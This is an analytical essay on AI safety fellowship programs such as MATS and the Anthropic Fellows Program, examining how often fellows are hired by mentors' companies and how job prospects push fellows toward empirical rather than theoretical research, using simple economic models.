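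### Kidd and Habryka on hiring pressure

In November 2025 Kidd argued about the effects of this with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse over several cohorts, and said half the fellows could not explain at the end of the program why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed. Someone who took part in two cohorts, several programs apart, found Habryka's description "somewhat true" of a few people but said most fellows were very concerned about the danger.

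Kidd agreed that the mentors had changed. He wrote that more and more of them "primarily care about research execution ability", usually in machine learning, rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy. He linked this to a move from theoretical to empirical mentors and called it "a feature, not a bug". His expert committee rates such mentors highly. He added that even most of the technical mentors Habryka admires look mainly for research ability and think people can learn strategy and research taste on the job. Kidd was also glad that fellows spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. He expected mentors to value strategic knowledge more again once AI took over some of the Iterators' work.

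Habryka answered that if people treat MATS as a hiring pipeline, "you will have huge amounts of pressure to produce line-worker talent". Large companies need many people who can carry out research others have planned. They also have the most money, and their jobs attract the most applicants. The field also needs people who can decide what is worth doing, but no employer wants as many of them. Habryka accepted that people can often learn research taste on the job. He was much more worried about recruiting people who don't care deeply about the risk. He also doubted that a mentor who does good research necessarily knows what matters most for the field.

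MATS's decisions support part of Habryka's argument. After its 2024 interviews, it decided to favor Iterators in admissions because they were comparatively easy to identify, train and place in existing organizations. Employer demand therefore influenced whom MATS admitted. But MATS also decided to give Connectors room to develop, and the demand for Iterators came from small nonprofits as well as frontier companies. Pressure to produce rank-and-file researchers would probably exist without the frontier companies, though it would be weaker.

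The two also disagreed about what mentors' ratings of fellows showed. Kidd said the ratings had consistently risen. Habryka suggested this was because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill, which MATS had become good at finding. The later analysis by MATS found no such rise in the four cohorts before summer 2026, whose average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind. Mentors may also judge fellows against their peers, in which case ratings could stay steady even if fellows got better or worse.

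Another commenter asked why scarce charitable money should make recruitment easier for some of the richest companies in the world. Kidd acknowledged the danger of focusing too much on popular agendas, especially when highly paid company staff and nonprofit funders have close ties. His remedies were a committee with members who disagree, rules on conflicts of interest, and selection for variety. These address which topics MATS supports, but they don't explain why charitable money should help those companies recruit.

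### Selection and steering

Company fellows could end up doing more experimental work because programs select people who already wanted to run experiments, because programs steer people toward experiments after they join, or both. Python requirements, coding tests and mentors' rankings apply before the fellowship begins, so they can change who enters without changing anyone's mind. If selection explains everything, rejected theorists may still do theory elsewhere, probably with less money and help, whereas steering would mean that some theorists who join stop doing theory.

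A comparison between fellows of company mentors and fellows of independent mentors could separate the two. Let e be the share of a group who want to do empirical work when they apply, and f the share who are doing it two years later. Write C for the company group and I for the independent one. Then the later difference between the groups has two parts:

f_C − f_I = (e_C − e_I) + [(f_C − e_C) − (f_I − e_I)]

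The first part is the difference at the start, which is due to selection. The part in square brackets is how much more the company group changed, which is an estimate of steering. Suppose that 90% of the company group and 60% of the independent group wanted empirical work at the start, and two years later the figures were 95% and 60%. Of the final 35-point difference, 30 points would come from selection and 5 from steering.

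The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed equally under the same mentors. That is doubtful here, because a group that starts at 90% has little room to rise. A better study would compare applicants who listed both a company stream and an independent one, and whom both streams would have accepted. Presumably some end up with each kind of mentor for reasons that have little to do with their interests, such as a stream being full. If those who went to the company stream later did more empirical work than the others, steering would be the likely cause.

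MATS already holds much of the information needed to answer the question, including five cohorts of applications, mentors' evaluations, a record of alumni publications and, for summer 2026, rankings by both applicants and streams, but its published work does not yet answer it. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* tracks the number of applicants, their education and whether they are still students, but not what they want to study. Completed applications rose from 878 for winter 2025 to 2,210 for summer 2026, so the mix of interests may have changed a great deal. MATS also has a survey of former fellows, but its respondents were self-selected and tend to be the more successful fellows. A survey of rejected applicants would help, particularly of those who narrowly missed an offer.

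Even good records from the time of application would miss some of this influence. A student might drop a theoretical project and spend six months learning to run experiments because the fellowships ask for it. On the application form, that student would look like someone who had always wanted to do empirical work. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people about their interests much earlier, such as when they take their first course on AI safety.

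## How many fellows are hired by their mentors' companies

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier company that publishes the share of its fellows it later hires. According to its latest figure, over 35% of fellows from past cohorts of the Anthropic Fellows Program have joined the company full-time. MATS and similar programs publish the share of their alumni who work in AI safety, which is much higher but includes people at every kind of employer.

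### Anthropic's figures

In December 2025 Anthropic announced that it had hired 40% of its first cohort of fellows full-time, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). Anthropic had planned that cohort for 10 to 15 people, so 40% would be roughly four to six hires. One more hire would have raised the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Anthropic's other figures count either full-time offers or people who joined the company. When it advertised for security fellows to start in May and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. In a July 2026 version of the advertisement, it gave a range of 25 to 50% for offers. In late 2026, when recruiting its January cohort, it gave a figure of over 35% for fellows who joined.

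A fellow who gets an offer can decline it to finish a doctorate, start an organization or work elsewhere, so within one cohort the share who join should usually be a little lower than the share with offers. The 40% and 35% figures cover different cohorts, so the difference between them isn't the share of fellows who declined. Some fellows may also leave without an offer and join a year later through an ordinary application. The figure of over 35% is the closest to a true conversion rate, since it counts people who took jobs and covers more than one small cohort. It includes only those who joined "to work full-time on AI safety", so it may leave out fellows who took other jobs at Anthropic.

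The range of 25 to 50% presumably means that the rate varied between cohorts, and chance could explain much of that variation. If each fellow in a cohort of 15 had a 35% chance of an offer, the standard deviation of the cohort's rate would be √(0.35 × 0.65 / 15), or about 12 percentage points. The fall from 40% to 35% is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has become less keen to hire its fellows.

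The total number of hires is probably between 50 and 80, which is a lot for a field this small. More than 200 people have taken part, and 35% of 200 is 70, but that calculation applies only if all 200 have finished. Some probably hadn't when Anthropic published the participant count and the 35% rate, because the page invited applications until October 18 and the four-month cohort that started in July would normally have ended in November. If 50 of the 200 were still fellows then, 35% of the remaining 150 would be about 53.

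Fellowships look even more important when measured by their share of a team's hires. In a 2025 advertisement for someone to lead the program, Anthropic wrote that its fellowship and similar programs had recently led to a majority of new hires on its Alignment Science team. This share differs from the conversion rate, which is the percentage of fellows who are hired. If a team's ten hires include six from a pool of 60 fellows, fellows make up 60% of its hires, but the conversion rate is only 10%. Anthropic gave no figures for this majority, and the similar programs probably include MATS. Still, applicants to that team in 2025 who had not been through such a program were competing for less than half of the places.

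### MATS alumni and their employers

MATS mainly measures whether people stay in the field. In autumn 2025 it reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an organization in the field. In autumn 2026 it reported that 75% of alumni from before 2026 were working in the field. The newer group includes people who had finished less than a year earlier, so the lower figure may only mean they had less time to find work. A harder job market would also lower the figure.

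According to the 2025 announcement, more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organizations. Of those named, only the first three are frontier companies. The AI Security Institute is part of the UK government, RAND is a policy research organization, and METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

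Even an exact count of MATS alumni at Anthropic would not show what share of the fellows mentored by Anthropic's staff were later hired there. The count would include people mentored at Redwood or a university, and leave out fellows mentored by Anthropic's staff who then went to METR. Outsiders could calculate the share if MATS published how many fellows each company's employees had supervised and how many of those fellows the same company later hired. MATS presumably has most of this information. On its page for the Anthropic stream, it says only that people "often" end up at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

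Testimonials on the MATS home page show that fellows of the same mentor can end up at different organizations. Four of the people quoted there worked under Evan Hubinger. Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein are now at Anthropic, while Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, both safety research organizations. Because MATS chose the testimonials, two out of four is not a reliable estimate of how often fellows join their mentors' companies. Treutlein's case is also hard to classify, because Hubinger mentored him before moving to Anthropic.

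In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, published in August 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and that seven of them (14%) were doing interpretability research at frontier companies. One of the seven, Arthur Conmy, works for Nanda and leads a team at Google DeepMind. Nanda does not name the other six people's employers, so between 2% and 14% of his former fellows do interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

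This is well below Anthropic's rate, but the two rates are hard to compare. Nanda counted only jobs in interpretability, and some of the 50 may still have been in the program. Anthropic also runs its fellowship partly to recruit, while Nanda's fellows belong to an independent program with many other employers around. Two of his alumni lead research teams at the AI Security Institute.

### Astra, LASR Labs and the other companies

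Constellation, which runs a research center in Berkeley, offers a five-month fellowship called Astra with mentors from companies, nonprofits and policy groups. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at organizations including Redwood, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Constellation does not say how many work at each.

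Astra is open about the connection between mentoring and hiring. Constellation tells applicants that many fellows "are expected to join organizations that are participating in Astra". Michael Chen worked with METR during the fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked under Buck Shlegeris and then got a job at Redwood, where he now runs a team. He has also become an Astra mentor. Redwood, METR and ARC all recruit through fellowships, although they don't train frontier models.

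LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, reports that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". This may include people who have since left the field, whereas Astra's figure is for current jobs. OpenAI is the only frontier company among the six employers that LASR Labs names, although several of the program's supervisors have come from Google DeepMind. The program also says that many alumni have continued to work with their supervisors, which could mean taking a job on the supervisor's team or only writing another paper together.

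OpenAI can't have a conversion rate yet, because the pilot fellowship it announced in April 2026 runs until February 5, 2027. Google DeepMind's researchers mentor fellows through outside programs, and MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes one example, a London stream with Victoria Krakovna. The company does not appear to have published how many of these fellows it hires.

### How a fellowship leads to a job

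A company that supervises a fellow sees far more of that person's work than it would in ordinary hiring. Anthropic expects fellows to work 40 hours a week for four months, which is nearly 700 hours. A mentor can see how a fellow reacts when an experiment fails, and whether the fellow's results hold up when someone else checks them. Anthropic doesn't guarantee any offers, but it tells applicants that strong performance may indicate that a fellow would fit in at the company. The fellowship is in effect a long work trial, though fellows also get training and usually produce a paper.

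In an earlier version of the program, according to the 2025 advertisement for a program lead, fellows started with about two months and could extend for another four, depending on their progress and performance. The lead would design the criteria for extensions and work with Anthropic's recruiters to place successful fellows at the company or at other safety organizations.

Evidence from MATS suggests that employers can learn a lot from such a trial that they can't learn from an application. In the three cohorts that MATS analyzed, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. These fellows had already passed a demanding selection, and applications are probably better at separating strong candidates from weak ones in the whole pool. But among the fellows selected, most of the variation in ratings seems to depend on things the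 applications didn't reveal.

Mentors' impressions have weaknesses too. MATS asks mentors to rate several aspects of a fellow's work, and a single factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in their ratings. The analysis calls this a halo effect, meaning a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to rate every part of it highly. A fellow whose project failed through bad luck may therefore look worse overall, which gives fellows who want a job another reason to avoid risky projects.

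Anthropic's fellowship is an expensive way to recruit. Each fellow's stipend and computing budget total around $125,000, not counting mentors' time. If 35% of fellows join the company, that is about $360,000 per hire. Anthropic also gets research from the fellows it doesn't hire, so recruitment is unlikely to be its only reason for running the program.

A mentor's reference can help a fellow get a job elsewhere. Of the 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 said the program had helped them by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by providing a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common answer, so MATS's conclusion that alumni named connections and credentials more often holds only if the answers about résumés, connections and references are added together. One person could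 presumably give all three.

References also affect who gets into the programs. MATS and OpenAI both require them. In the MATS analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organization was the type most strongly associated with selection. Someone who has done one fellowship can get such a reference more easily and use it to apply for another.

Mentors in the Anthropic stream at MATS often supervise projects together and generally share infrastructure, so a fellow may learn a way of running experiments that several of them use. Several Anthropic researchers can also form an opinion of the same fellow. Constellation handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's program and runs the Berkeley workspace where Anthropic's fellows can work. OpenAI also offers its fellows places there, and the center has more than 300 visitors a week. Fellows of one company can therefore easily meet people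 from another, and conversion rates don't count any hires that result.

Extension funding lets fellows who stay on at MATS finish a paper, apply for jobs and wait for answers without having to leave the field to earn money. In the Anthropic stream, fellows frequently get both funding and continued mentorship after the main program, so their mentors may have watched them work for most of a year by the time a job opens. The extension also delays hiring, since someone who finished the main program in August may not look for a job until the following spring.

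### From fellow to mentor

Nina Panickssery studied biomedical engineering at Imperial College London and worked as a software engineer at the payments company Stripe before moving into machine learning research. In summer 2023 she joined a MATS cohort of 60 fellows and 15 mentors and worked under Hubinger, who was by then at Anthropic. According to MATS's *Nina Panickssery*, that cohort had four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension.

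Panickssery's main paper from the program, co-authored with Hubinger, was about steering Llama 2, a language model whose weights Meta had released, so she could show an Anthropic researcher what she could do without access to Anthropic's own models. The paper later won an award at a leading conference on language processing. After MATS she joined Anthropic as a research scientist. In 2024 she and Joe Benton, who now mentors in the Anthropic stream at MATS, were among the co-authors of a study of "many-shot jailbreaking". She has since mentored in MATS and SPAR, and writes that she also works with safety researchers through the Anthropic Fellows Program.

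There is no public record of what Hubinger told Anthropic about her, or of whether she would have applied anyway. She had already worked as an engineer, which safety teams value, and in 2023 she also published two studies of how neural networks generalize with another collaborator, Dmitry Vaintrob. MATS may have helped her join Anthropic sooner, or she might not have joined without it, but it isn't possible to tell which from her career alone.

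It also raises the question of what counts as a safety job. Panickssery now does research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Some of this research is about safety, such as a 2025 project on filtering training data to make models safer. But when MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, two people with pretraining jobs at Anthropic described their work as "AI capabilities", meaning work that makes models more capable, and one said the job also included alignment. Figures for alumni who work "in AI safety" depend on how each program classifies people like these.

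### Who would have got the job anyway

Anthropic selects fellows for many of the same qualities it wants in employees, so some of them would have joined the company without a fellowship. According to Anthropic, a little over 35% of fellows join. The program's effect is the difference between that share and the share of the same people who would have joined if the program had not existed, which nobody can observe directly. If that second share is 10%, the fellowship raised these people's chances of joining by about 25 percentage points. If it is 30%, the program mostly gave Anthropic an early look at people it was going to hire anyway.

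h₀ may have been high for Conmy, the only former fellow whom Nanda names as working for him. Nanda says Conmy already had several very good interpretability papers before the program, though Conmy told him that the mentoring still added a fair amount. By contrast, five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had done little interpretability before, and he thought they were doing very well. If frontier companies later hire people like them, the fellowship probably contributed more to their hiring than to Conmy's.

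Alumni give MATS a lot of credit. In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Of the alumni who answered a question about their progress, only 8% said MATS had not contributed to it. One wrote that the skills and the workshop paper from MATS had "led directly" to a job in alignment. Another had been applying for safety jobs for years without success. But people are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, and those who are grateful to a program are more likely to answer its survey.

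Even the basic employment figures are uncertain because many alumni didn't respond. The 2024 survey got answers from 72 people, or 46% of the roughly 157 alumni of the first four programs. Of those 72, 56 (78%) were working on alignment. The share of all alumni would be 36% if none of the other 85 were still in the field, and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule out a figure far below 78%. Also, 29% of respondents were doing independent research and only 49% had a job or internship, so many people "working on alignment" had no employer.

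The 2025 survey has the same problem. It also has a column for work at a "frontier lab" that would put about 86 of 106 respondents, or 81%, at frontier companies. That includes all 18 people in the newest group, who can hardly all have had such jobs already, because that year's summer program had only just ended or was still running. The column probably measures something else or contains an error, so it should not be used as a placement rate.

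A better estimate would compare people who narrowly got into a program with people who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be similar in ability and ambition, so if many more of the first group later worked at a frontier company, the program would be the likely reason. MATS could try this with its summer 2026 round, in which it waitlisted about 63 applicants. It would have to group applicants by their original ranking, because some on the waitlist may have got in when others declined.

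One round would probably have too few applicants to show whether the program affects hiring by frontier companies. Suppose that 20% of 63 narrowly admitted applicants later joined a frontier company and 10% of the 63 on the waitlist did. The estimated effect would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 22, so the program might have had no effect. With three rounds of the same size and results, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 17. To measure whether fellows join their own mentor's company, MATS would need still more data, since each company's stream accounts for only a small part of the waitlist.

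Such a study would also measure only the effect on borderline applicants. The strongest fellows may be the most likely to get an offer, but they may also have been the most likely to get one without the fellowship. Even if the fellowship raises fellows' chances of being hired, it does not necessarily create more jobs. If a team has ten vacancies and fills six with former fellows, some of those six have taken jobs that other applicants would have got. In that case the fellowship changes who does the work, and perhaps how they were trained, more than the size of the team.

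Some rejected applicants still get mentoring. In summer 2025, five people who did not make it past Nanda's exploration phase found other mentors at MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten of them write papers anyway. People whom MATS turns down can also apply to Astra, LASR Labs or Anthropic's own program. If many are accepted, comparing fellows with waitlisted applicants will underestimate the effect of mentoring, because much of the comparison group will have had a mentor too.

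## How job prospects weigh on a fellow's choice of topic

A fellow may give up a slow or abstract project that the mentor would have welcomed, because future employers will want something they can judge. The MATS mentor who chose fellows happy to spend the whole program thinking wrote in the same comment under Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* that fellows' careers "will benefit most from legible projects", even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking carefully. "Legible" here means that any employer or funder could judge the work, not only AI labs.

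The commenter is probably Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work on alignment at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI. According to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, his fellows have a lot of freedom, as long as they aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. One of them extended results on Löbian cooperation (the kind of proof that makes two FairBots cooperate) to agents that reason with probabilities. This fits the comment well, though the dates fit less well. The commenter recalls interning with Owain Evans in 2017, while The Org's *Richard Ngo* lists his internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Evans then worked, in the summer of 2018.

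The commenter spent that internship "basically sitting around and thinking about AI safety for three months". It produced some blog posts but nothing particularly legible, though the commenter believes it led to deeper thinking later. That experience probably explains the mentor's choice of fellows, but the comment predates any results. Even if a mentor tells fellows that they don't need a paper, their next employer may still want one.

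The commenter has only thin evidence that the pressure changes what fellows do. A large majority of the projects at a MATS poster session looked "shallow", but the commenter only skimmed them and concedes that deep work is hard to finish in three months. The commenter wants people who try to understand how intelligence works, whether in the abstract or in neural networks, and so doesn't object to experiments as such. The same pressure could therefore move an experimenter from a hard question about networks to an easy one.

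### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a fellow has to choose between a theoretical project and an experimental one. Let p_E be the chance of a job at a frontier company after the experimental project and p_T the chance after the theoretical one. Let J be how much more the fellow values that job than whatever they would do without it, and V the extra personal value of doing theory, such as interest in the subject or a belief that it matters more. The fellow picks theory only if

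V > (p_E − p_T) × J

With the invented values p_E = 35%, p_T = 5% and J = $200,000, the right-hand side is 0.30 × $200,000 = $60,000. A fellow who would give up $80,000 to work on theory therefore chooses theory, while one who would give up only $40,000 runs experiments. J is measured in dollars for convenience, but it can also include good colleagues or the hope of making a dangerous technology safer.

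Individual decisions of this kind could add up to a large shift toward experiments, even if no mentor asks for anything and no fellow's taste changes. Suppose fellows' values of V are spread evenly between −$100,000 and $100,000, where a negative value means that the fellow prefers experiments. Half of them would choose theory if jobs didn't matter, but only a fifth would with a threshold of $60,000.

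How much job prospects influence the choice depends on the fellow's skills. A strong mathematician who codes slowly might have only a 10% chance of a company job even after an experimental project. The threshold then falls to $10,000, and this person gives up little by choosing theory. Fellows who could do either kind of work well give up the most, and they presumably include the Connectors whom MATS wants to develop.

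It is hard to find out how the choice of topic affects a fellow's chances of being hired. Over 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic, but all past fellows did empirical projects, so the figure doesn't show how a theorist would have fared. Fellows' beliefs about their chances also affect their choice. If they underestimate a company's interest in theorists, they will avoid theory for no good reason, and the company could easily correct this by telling them how interested it is.

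### What counts as a good record

Advice to newcomers supports the commenter's premise that careers reward visible output. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide on LessWrong, holds that output helps a career much more than the name of a fellowship does. It ranks a forum post or preprint lowest, then a paper at a machine learning conference, then a paper at a top one, with extra credit for first authorship. Newcomers need such a record to get a job and to move from one fellowship to a more selective one. Anthropic's autumn 2025 cohort, for example, had 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications.

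In a survey of an earlier MATS cohort, over 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the program. The survey doesn't show that this changed their choice of topic.

Top machine learning conferences also accept papers that prove theorems, so this ranking doesn't shut out theorists entirely. It is a bigger disadvantage for someone who spends months looking for the right definition and has only an essay to show for it. Ngo would value that essay. MATS lists no required qualifications for his stream and says he is excited about applicants who have written great blog posts. But even a mentor who wants people to sit and think has to choose them based on something they have written.

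### Career concerns

In a 1999 paper on managers, the economist Bengt Holmström explained why people may work hard even if nobody pays them for results. They are building a reputation. A manager's output is y = θ + a + ε, where θ is ability, a is effort and ε is luck. Neither the manager nor the employers know θ at the start. Employers see the output but not the effort, so they subtract the effort they expect and treat the rest as a noisy sign of ability. If ability and luck are normally distributed, each extra unit of output raises their estimate of ability by

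k = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + σ_ε²)

Here σ_θ² is the variance of ability as employers see it, and σ_ε² is the variance of luck. The manager increases effort until the burden of a little more equals k times the value of a better reputation. Employers foresee this, so the effort doesn't fool them, but a manager who slacked off would look less able. The incentive weakens over a career because σ_θ² shrinks as employers become surer of the manager's ability. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model, but the model's results stayed qualitatively the same.

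Holmström's model is about how hard people work, so applying it to what they work on takes an extra step. A few months of theory are probably weaker evidence of a researcher's ability than a few months of experiments, because a good theorist can easily have no results by then. If σ_θ² is 1 and the variance of luck is 1 for experiments and 9 for theory, then k is 0.5 for experiments and 0.1 for theory, so the same extra output improves an experimenter's reputation five times as much as a theorist's.

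A high hiring bar gives fellows a reason to avoid theory, even if employers know how noisy a signal of ability it is and so don't think worse of theorists on average. Suppose a company hires only people whose estimated ability is at least half a standard deviation above the mean. Before the project, the employer's eventual estimate has a standard deviation of √k, which is 0.71 for experiments and 0.32 for theory. An average fellow therefore clears the bar 24% of the time after an experimental project and 6% of the time after a theoretical one. The numbers are again invented, but the gap appears even though the fellow is equally good at both and the company has no prejudice against theory.

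The advantage shifts to theoretical projects for fellows whom employers already rate above the bar. If employers initially rate a fellow one standard deviation above the mean, the fellow stays above the bar 94% of the time after a theoretical project and 76% of the time after an experimental one, because an experiment is more likely to change employers' minds. Established researchers can therefore work on theory with less risk to their job prospects, but most fellows are newcomers who still have to show employers that they meet the bar.

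*MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, by a fellow who attended from January to March 2026, advises fellows without strong papers or famous collaborators to forget about job applications during the main program and put the time into the project, since a good reference from the mentor is worth far more. Established fellows, in this view, lose less by job-hunting. This is one person's opinion, but that person had no first-author papers at top conferences and no formal research experience.

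References could also protect theorists. A mentor who has met a fellow every week can vouch for good thinking that never became a paper, which in Holmström's terms reduces the noise. A reference helps only if the employer trusts the mentor's judgment. A company mentor's colleagues probably do, but may find it harder to interpret praise from an independent theorist they have never worked with.

### Tasks that are hard to measure

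After choosing a project, a fellow still has to divide the week between running experiments and thinking about what they mean. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. Its example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking, which the tests didn't measure.

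In the central case of the model, a worker's cost depends only on the total attention given to all tasks. Let t₁ be the hours that a fellow spends on experiments and t₂ the hours spent on thinking, with career rewards of α₁ and α₂ per hour. The fellow gains

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

A fellow who moves an hour from thinking to experiments works no harder and gains the difference between the career rewards for the two. If nobody can measure the thinking, its reward is close to zero, and a fellow who cared only about their career would move every hour to experiments. Real fellows stop earlier because they care about the answer. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores performance, even when an employer can measure one of the tasks well.

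Fellowships pay a fixed stipend, which doesn't depend on producing measurable results. But fellows who want a job afterward still have a reason to choose work that produces them. An independent mentor can do little to change this, but a frontier company can do more because it decides what to hire for.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating tasks into different jobs, so that one worker has strong incentives to do the tasks that are easy to measure and another has weaker incentives to do the rest. For alignment, this would mean giving theorists secure jobs instead of asking every fellow to fit some theory around the experiments. This would suit ARC's mathematicians better than Connectors, who need to do both theory and experiments.

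The employer in these examples wants the hard-to-measure work but has trouble rewarding it, whereas an AI company may not want much theory. Better ways of judging theoretical work would bring some fellows back to it if the problem is measurement, but not if the company simply prefers experiments. Anthropic's description of AI research as an empirical science suggests that this preference is at least part of the explanation.

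### What the jobs pay

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement online in March 2026, lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, plus equity, for exploratory experimental research. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience and some experience with empirical AI projects, and it holds all interviews in Python. It also looks for people who "prefer fast-moving collaborative projects to extensive solo efforts". Someone who spent a fellowship working alone on a proof would have little to show on any of these points.

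Anthropic's fellows earn much less than its staff, though still a lot for trainees. Rumage calculates that their stipend is a little more than $65,000 over four months. At that rate they would earn about $200,000 in a full year, and Anthropic's lowest staff salary is 75% higher. The MATS stipend of $6,400 a month would be $76,800 over a year, not counting housing and meals. Anthropic's lowest salary is about four and a half times that.

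Theorists are at a disadvantage in pay even before they apply for jobs. MATS advertises the same stipend for everyone in its cohort, but Anthropic's fellowship pays more and is open only to people who will do empirical work.

The $200,000 used for J above would be right for a fellow whose alternative was a job at $150,000, if the company paid its minimum and the fellow thought only one year ahead. Over three years the difference would be $600,000, and with the same invented probabilities the threshold for choosing theory would rise to $180,000. Taxes would reduce the difference, and equity could increase it a great deal. Some fellows also expect to give away much of what they earn, and Anthropic offers to match donations of equity. A high salary may attract these fellows as a way to do more good, even if they don't want the money for themselves.

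The pay gap matters to the choice of topic because the highly paid alignment jobs that Anthropic advertises are experimental. The gap doesn't in itself favour experiments, since an experimenter at a nonprofit may give up just as much pay as a theorist there.

The price of computing power also affects the choice. The 2026 retrospective recounts how its author had expected to pay for experiments at home on an engineer's salary, and learned at MATS that this was largely impossible. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Missing out on a company job therefore does less damage to a theorist's research, which can continue on some savings, than to an experimenter's, which may have to stop. Some fellows will count this in theory's favour.

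### Where theorists can find work and money

The field offers theorists several kinds of support, but fewer of the ordinary jobs that frontier companies provide. ARC recruits theorists through MATS. Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, and Iliad have run a joint residency, which Kidd cites as an incubator for new research agendas. The UK AI Security Institute funds outside research through its Alignment Project, and universities hire mathematicians and computer scientists who can choose to work on alignment.

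Theorists who rely on residencies or grants may not have to meet frontier companies' hiring criteria, but they still need regular results to persuade funders each time their support ends. A permanent university post gives more lasting freedom, though it usually comes only after years of publishing.

Some mentors who work on theory also have no jobs to offer. Ngo and Abram Demski both work independently, so their fellows have to look for jobs elsewhere, whereas fellows in the Anthropic stream work with people whose employer is hiring. Ngo's work is also far from what most employers want. MATS describes one of his streams as highly abstract, philosophical and exploratory, aimed at a theory of how a coalition of smaller agents can make up a larger one.

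The *Roadmap* gives a personal estimate that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work. That share doesn't show that theorists have worse odds of being hired. If 15% of the posts were theoretical and only 10% of the applicants were theorists, theory would be the easier way in. To judge their odds, newcomers need to know the number of qualified applicants for each post, not just the number of posts.

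Competition for posts of all kinds is probably growing. Kidd wrote in 2025 that applications from prospective fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of researchers in the field was growing by only 1.25. If both rates held for two years, the number of applicants per researcher would roughly double, and standing out would matter even more.

For people who leave a job to enter the field, the *Roadmap* recommends transition grants from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. It warns that the move typically takes a year or more. MATS's research managers help fellows with grant applications, which is especially useful to those with no prospective employer.

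More theory posts would make theory more attractive to fellows even if company salaries stayed the same. Suppose a theory post is worth $100,000 more to a fellow than having no research job, and the chance of getting such a post is 25% after a theoretical project and 5% after an experimental one. This raises the expected value of choosing theory over experiment by 0.20 × $100,000 = $20,000, so the threshold falls from $60,000 to $40,000. In the group of fellows imagined above, the share who choose theory would rise from 20% to 30%.

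### Facts that don't fit the model

Most MATS fellows who want an extension get one. When Kidd mentioned that few fellows came to workshops on AI strategy, a reader suspected that they were too busy competing for extension funding. Kidd replied that the pressure might not be that large, since 75% of all fellows in the previous program had received an extension. MATS has since reported accepting roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts. If both figures held for the same cohort, about 94% of its fellows applied, so the high acceptance rate can't be due to weaker fellows not applying.

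Even so, fellows can have a strong incentive to choose topics that produce early results when 80% of applicants are accepted. Suppose three quarters of applicants have clear early results and 90% of them are accepted, while only half of the remaining quarter, who have none, are accepted. The overall rate is still 80%, but a fellow without results is five times as likely to be rejected. MATS could check this by publishing separate acceptance rates for theoretical and empirical projects.

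Extensions also let fellows start slowly. Many fellows interviewed for *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* said that the extension was often the only place where they produced legible work. One of them, Sara Price, valued the extra time to explore independently. These fellows finished the main program without strong results for publication and still received funding. A fellow who knows this can take more risks in the first three months, but will still need something to show before first applying for a job. According to the 2026 retrospective, MATS is happy for fellows to leave the extension early if they find a job.

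Some fellows don't go after the best-paid job. About a tenth of MATS alumni had co-founded an organization by autumn 2025, although Kidd argues that research jobs in AI safety bring higher pay and status than founding something. These founders evidently place a high value on independence or their own ideas. But not all of them have escaped the pull toward visible results, because founders need money from philanthropists or investors. Kidd advises them to start with a one-page pitch.

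Many of the people in these programs don't seem to be driven by money either. The 2026 retrospective reports that the Anthropic mentors in particular worked extremely hard, and not for pay, stock or promotion. If fellows are like them, salaries may matter less than the figures above suggest. The jobs could still matter a great deal, because someone who thinks that disaster is near, and that people inside the companies have the best chance of preventing it, may want a company job more than someone who only wants the salary.

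If the commenter is Ngo, his own career is a counterexample. According to The Org, he joined DeepMind as a research engineer in October 2018, a month after his internship ended. Spending three months thinking, with little to show for it, evidently didn't stop a frontier company from hiring him. But the field was much smaller then, and a fellow who tried the same today would compete with hundreds of people who have papers.

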